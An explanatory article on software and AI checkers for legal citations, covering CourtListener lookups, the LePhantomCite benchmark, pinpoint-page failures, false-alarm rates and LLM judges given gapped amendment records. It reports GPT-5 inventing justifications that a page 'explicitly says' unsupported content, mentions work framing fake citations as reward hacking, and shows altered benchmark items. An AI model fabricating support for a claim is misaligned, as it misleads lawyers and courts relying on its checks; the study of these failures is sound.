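Checking citations by hand is slow, and some briefs contain more than 1,000. With the right source text, software can look up whether a section exists, which case begins on a given page and whether a quotation occurs in the source. A person or a language model still has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim, because that depends on what both mean and can't be looked up.

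### What a lookup can settle

CourtListener, the free collection of US court opinions, has a lookup tool for case citations. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the tool picks out the citations in up to 64,000 characters of text and compares them with 18.1 million on record. These examples show the main results:

| Citation | Result |
|---|---|
| 576 U.S. 644 | Found: *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
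| 1 U.S. 200 | Not found |
| 33 Umbrella 422 | Rejected, because the tool knows no series of court reports with that name |
| 1 H. 150 | Ambiguous, because cases in an Ohio series and a Hawaii series both match |

"Found" means only that some case has that number. The number given for the invented "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", 995 F.2d 348, belongs to a case with a different name, so the software would have to compare names to catch the error. Comparing names also causes false alarms. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a trial in which a checker based on CourtListener caught the reviewer's made-up citations but also rejected real cases, some because the brief abbreviated their names and others because they had only a Westlaw number.

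A citation that a checker can't find isn't necessarily fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore labels a legal citation "unverifiable" if CourtListener can't match it. Every checker needs a verdict like this in addition to "real" and "fabricated".

CourtListener's tool doesn't cover statutes, and a lookup for statutes has the same problem with gaps. The registry in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* listed Ukrainian provisions that courts had cited, so a real article could be missing because no collected judgment mentioned it. A sparse early copy of the registry flagged 54 citations in one system's answers, all of them real. A fuller copy flagged only four articles across the whole study. Two had numbers beyond the end of their codes, such as Article 393 of a Housing Code that stops at 193. The third was real, and the fourth, Article 261 of the Labour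 Code, was missing from every available edition and may have been repealed. A lookup can distinguish a repealed article from an invented one only if its database keeps repealed articles.

Quotations are easier to check once the software has the source. A text search finds a changed word immediately, though it also reports harmless differences, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking".

### How LePhantomCite tests a checker

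Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a dataset of 1,300 short excerpts, to measure how well AI systems find faulty case citations. The first 1,000 come from 245 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 are the model-written holdings from *Large Legal Fictions* that the Princeton team had checked by hand.

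The dataset contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. Each faulty citation has one of five types of error.

| Error | Number | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 158 | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 |
| Wrong case name | 189 | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 177 | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 |
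| Misquotation | 167 | "falls within those carveouts" | "resides within those exclusions" |
| Misrepresentation | 416 | "These rules" cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge | "Any private policies" cannot support such a claim "under Kansas law" |

The checker is an agent that keeps a written record of what it has established:

1. It lists the citations, quotations and stated holdings in the excerpt and marks each as pending.
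2. It chooses one of eight actions. It can look up a citation, search CourtListener or the web, open an opinion, search or read it, take notes, or reason without using a tool.
3. It updates its list after each action, marking an item as correct or hallucinated once it has enough evidence.
4. It returns the passages it considers faulty, after at most 30 steps.

One excerpt cites *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. GPT-5 looked it up in CourtListener and found nothing, which is where a simple lookup would have stopped. It then searched the web, found a federal court document that cites the same case under the same number, and correctly accepted the citation.

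### Results by type of error

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on 390 excerpts. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows four of the six systems. All figures are percentages, and the first five rows give recall.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
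| Wrong case name | 100.0 | 83.8 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 52.8 | 3.6 | 50.9 | 18.9 |
| Misquotation | 95.2 | 71.7 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2 | 66.4 | 48.9 | 60.3 |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| Precision | 40.8 | 76.1 | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| F1 | 55.0 | 68.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Opus 4.8 in 2026, and newer models have replaced both. The margin of error reported for Claude Code's 3.6 percent is too wide for so low a figure. But given its overall recall, Claude Code could have caught only about three of the 53 wrong pinpoints in the test, so the 3.6 percent is probably about right.

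The perfect scores on nonexistent citations come from an easy test. The test used made-up series of court reports, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a program with a list of real series could reject the citations without searching for a case. Chatbots often invent cases in real series, which are harder to detect.

The 300 model-written holdings also make misrepresentation easier to detect. They share a simple format, a statement followed by "See" and a citation, and 258 of them are wrong. A checker that flagged all 300 would be right 86 percent of the time without comparing any of them with the law.

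Access to search raised GPT-5's recall from 58.2 to 84.4 percent and its F1 from 45.2 to 55.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash also found more errors with search, but it raised so many more false alarms that its F1 fell from 32.0 to 27.0.

### What the scores count

Liu and colleagues count passages of text rather than whole citations or excerpts. A flagged passage is correct if it contains a passage marked as faulty, or is contained in one. This rule is lenient, because a checker can flag a whole paragraph over one wrong page number and still be scored as correct. A single citation can also produce several flags, for its name, page and quotation. Under the researchers' definition of recall, two flags on the same error could count as two successes.

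Anyone who knows a system's recall and F1 can work out its precision by rearranging the formula for F1:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)

For GPT-5, this gives 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41, which agrees with the published 40.8 percent. About six in ten flags were false alarms.

The recall figures also fit a test with 314 errors, of which GPT-5 found 265 and missed 49. Its precision was 40.8 percent, so it must have raised about 385 false alarms, roughly one per excerpt.

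### Why pinpoint citations fared worst

Checking a pinpoint citation requires knowing where each printed page begins. Commercial publishers created much of this page numbering, and free copies of opinions often lack it. Of the opinions the agents opened, 19.9 percent had no usable text or no page numbers. In one excerpt, GPT-5 confirmed that both quotations from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* were genuine but couldn't confirm their page, because CourtListener's copy had no page markers.

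Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute most of the failures to missing information rather than the model's ability. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they give this explanation for an earlier result in which GPT-5 caught only 18.2 percent of wrong pinpoint citations.

Judging by their own figures, access is only part of the explanation. Of GPT-5's 49 misses, 18 occurred because it ran out of steps and 15 because of reliability failures, such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. Some of the 18 may still be access problems, since a failed search for page numbers uses up steps. GPT-5 also wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in 39.7 percent of excerpts.

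A separate experiment, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), removed the access problem by putting the text of the cited page in the prompt. It used real citations from about 2,000 examples in court opinions and 750 in briefs, and changed either the case or only the page. Fourteen configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models had to decide whether the source supported the claim. They caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs.

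In one example, an opinion quotes page 364 of a decision about a Trump casino for the rule that courts must analyse statements "in context". Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something that isn't there. It invented a justification like this for about two thirds of the errors it missed.

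A few of the misses may not be real errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 percent of the time. But in 92 percent of GPT-5's misses that involved a quotation, the quoted words weren't on the page. A text search would have caught most of those, so a checker should run one before using a model to judge the citation.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. On court opinions, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but they also raised more false alarms by flagging correct citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical without making them more selective. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms rose from 11.9 to 36.4 percent of correct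 citations. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since the share of wrong pages it caught rose from 36.5 to 51.5 percent while its false alarms rose only from 4.1 to 5.1 percent.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Nearly a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are faulty. The share is probably much lower in most real briefs, where a checker with the same error rates would have lower precision.

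At the dataset's error rate, 246 of every 1,000 citations would be faulty and 754 correct. GPT-5 would find about 208 of the errors and raise about 301 false alarms, or 0.40 per correct citation. If only 20 of the 1,000 were faulty, GPT-5 would find 17 of them and raise 392 false alarms at the same rates, so someone would have to review 409 flags to find 17 errors.

In general, if *s* is the share of citations that are faulty, *r* is recall and *a* is the number of false alarms per correct citation:

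precision = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *a*)

For Claude Code with Opus 4.8, *a* is about 0.064. The table shows how precision would change for both systems.

| Share of citations that are faulty | GPT-5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (LePhantomCite) | 41% | 76% |
| 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 2% | 4% | 17% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

These rough estimates treat each flagged passage as one flag on one citation and assume that false alarms per correct citation stay constant. The effect doesn't depend on those assumptions, and it also occurs with scientific references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, calculated that if 2 percent of references were faulty, the best independent checkers would find one real fault for every 6 to 10 flags, and the worst would find fewer than one for every 35 flags.

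Giving a model more databases doesn't necessarily help. When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 use search tools, it wrongly flagged 43 percent of correct references, more than triple the rate without them, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based program checked each reference first and passed only the uncertain ones to the model. The system found 99 percent of the faults and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of correct references. If 2 percent of references were faulty, about one in three of its flags would be right. However, the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar errors.

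### Do LLM judges notice that a document has been replaced?

A citation can pass all the checks described so far and still rely on a text that is no longer in force. To help an LLM judge catch this, developers sometimes give it an amendment record, a list of which document replaced which. In November 2026, Shah and colleagues tested what happens when that record has gaps.

They used internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes in a numbered series called RFCs. Its index states exactly which RFC replaced which, so the researchers had a reliable answer key without needing legal experts. They chose 48 replacements. For each one, they wrote a faulty answer and three correct answers that a careless judge might reject:

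- The faulty answer cites the old document for a date after its replacement. One cites RFC 6312, on mobile networks, as current in October 2026, although RFC 6342 had replaced it.
- One correct answer cites the new document for the same date.
- Another cites the old document for a date before the replacement existed.
- The last cites a different old document that a newer one updated but did not replace.

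The third kind of answer reveals when a judge rejects answers just because the document is old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faulty answers but also rejected 43 of the 48 correct answers about the earlier date.

The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence in the abstracts announced the replacement. A judge got credit only if it gave replacement as the reason for its objection. With a complete record, the four judges in the main test each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup would also have caught them.

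The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught, depending on what it received with the texts.

| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
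| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini caught 23 faults when it had only the texts. When it had the same texts plus the faulty record, it caught only one and passed the other 23 without objection. The phrase "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but it lowered the scores almost as much as the false "in force".

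Trusting a record that looks official isn't unreasonable, and it also prevented mistakes. Gemini wrongly rejected 6 of the 48 answers about updated documents when it had only the texts, and GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8. With the record, neither rejected any. The warning helped both models catch most of the errors they had missed with the record, but it brought back exactly as many false alarms. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

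The reply format explains some of the judges' failures to report faults. When Shah and colleagues added an option to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults. The other judges used it for three at most, so the format doesn't explain most of their failures.

The drop is probably not due to which replacements the researchers happened to remove, because a second random selection, which shared 12 faults with the first, also lowered every judge's score. But 24 faults are too few to rank the judges, and the change for Claude after a warning was not statistically significant.

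The result is harder to apply to legislation. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new RFCs had nearly identical titles, which made the replacement easy to guess. Where the titles differed, Claude caught 7 of 15 faults from the texts alone and Gemma caught 2. The test also used abstracts, not full documents, and covered only complete replacements. Legislatures more often amend a few words of a section, and a model comparing abstracts would be unlikely to notice such a change.

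A developer could avoid the worst of the problem by having the judge read the texts before it sees the record, then sending any disagreement to a person. The judge could still find gaps in the record, but the person would also have to review its false alarms.

### Would open legal data help?

Liu and colleagues propose free public access to all US court opinions, in an official format with page numbers. PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. People without lawyers account for most known American cases of AI-invented citations and are the least likely to be able to pay these fees.

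Free collections have grown quickly. CourtListener's lookup tool covered almost ten million citations at launch, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024), and now covers about twice as many. *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) describes a free connector that lets AI agents search the collection directly. But CourtListener still lacks some opinions and doesn't show whether a decision is still good law.

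CanLII, a free nonprofit database, covers courts in every Canadian jurisdiction, and one tribunal reasoned that anybody could check an AI-generated citation with "a simple search on CanLII". An American court can't assume that everyone has a similar way to check. But CanLII doesn't allow access by automated agents, so free access for readers doesn't by itself make automatic checking possible.

The case for open data is strongest for human readers and for page numbers, and weaker for reducing false alarms. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener didn't have, and GPT-5 flagged 33 of them. If each produced only one flag, that is less than a tenth of GPT-5's roughly 385 false alarms. The share is about the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which flagged 87 of them and raised about 1,000 false alarms in all. These figures don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that missing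 data caused a "substantial share" of weaker models' false alarms, unless each missing citation set off several flags. Verma's experiment also shows that models still miss many errors when given the right page.

The current wording of US federal law is already free, but software that checks citations to statutes also needs earlier versions, the dates when each was in force and a list of repealed provisions. Prior and colleagues had to use a private website for past German law. A government that publishes this history should also state where it is incomplete, since the judges in the RFC test did badly when gaps in the record were not marked.

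Liu and colleagues also suggest that courts automatically screen documents at filing. At GPT-5's false alarm rate, a clerk would spend most of the time clearing correct citations that had been flagged, and a false accusation could harm someone without a lawyer. It would be more practical to flag only the cases that a lookup can't find. The court could then ask the filer for a copy of each missing case, as Judge Castel did in *Mata*, before anyone decides it is fabricated.
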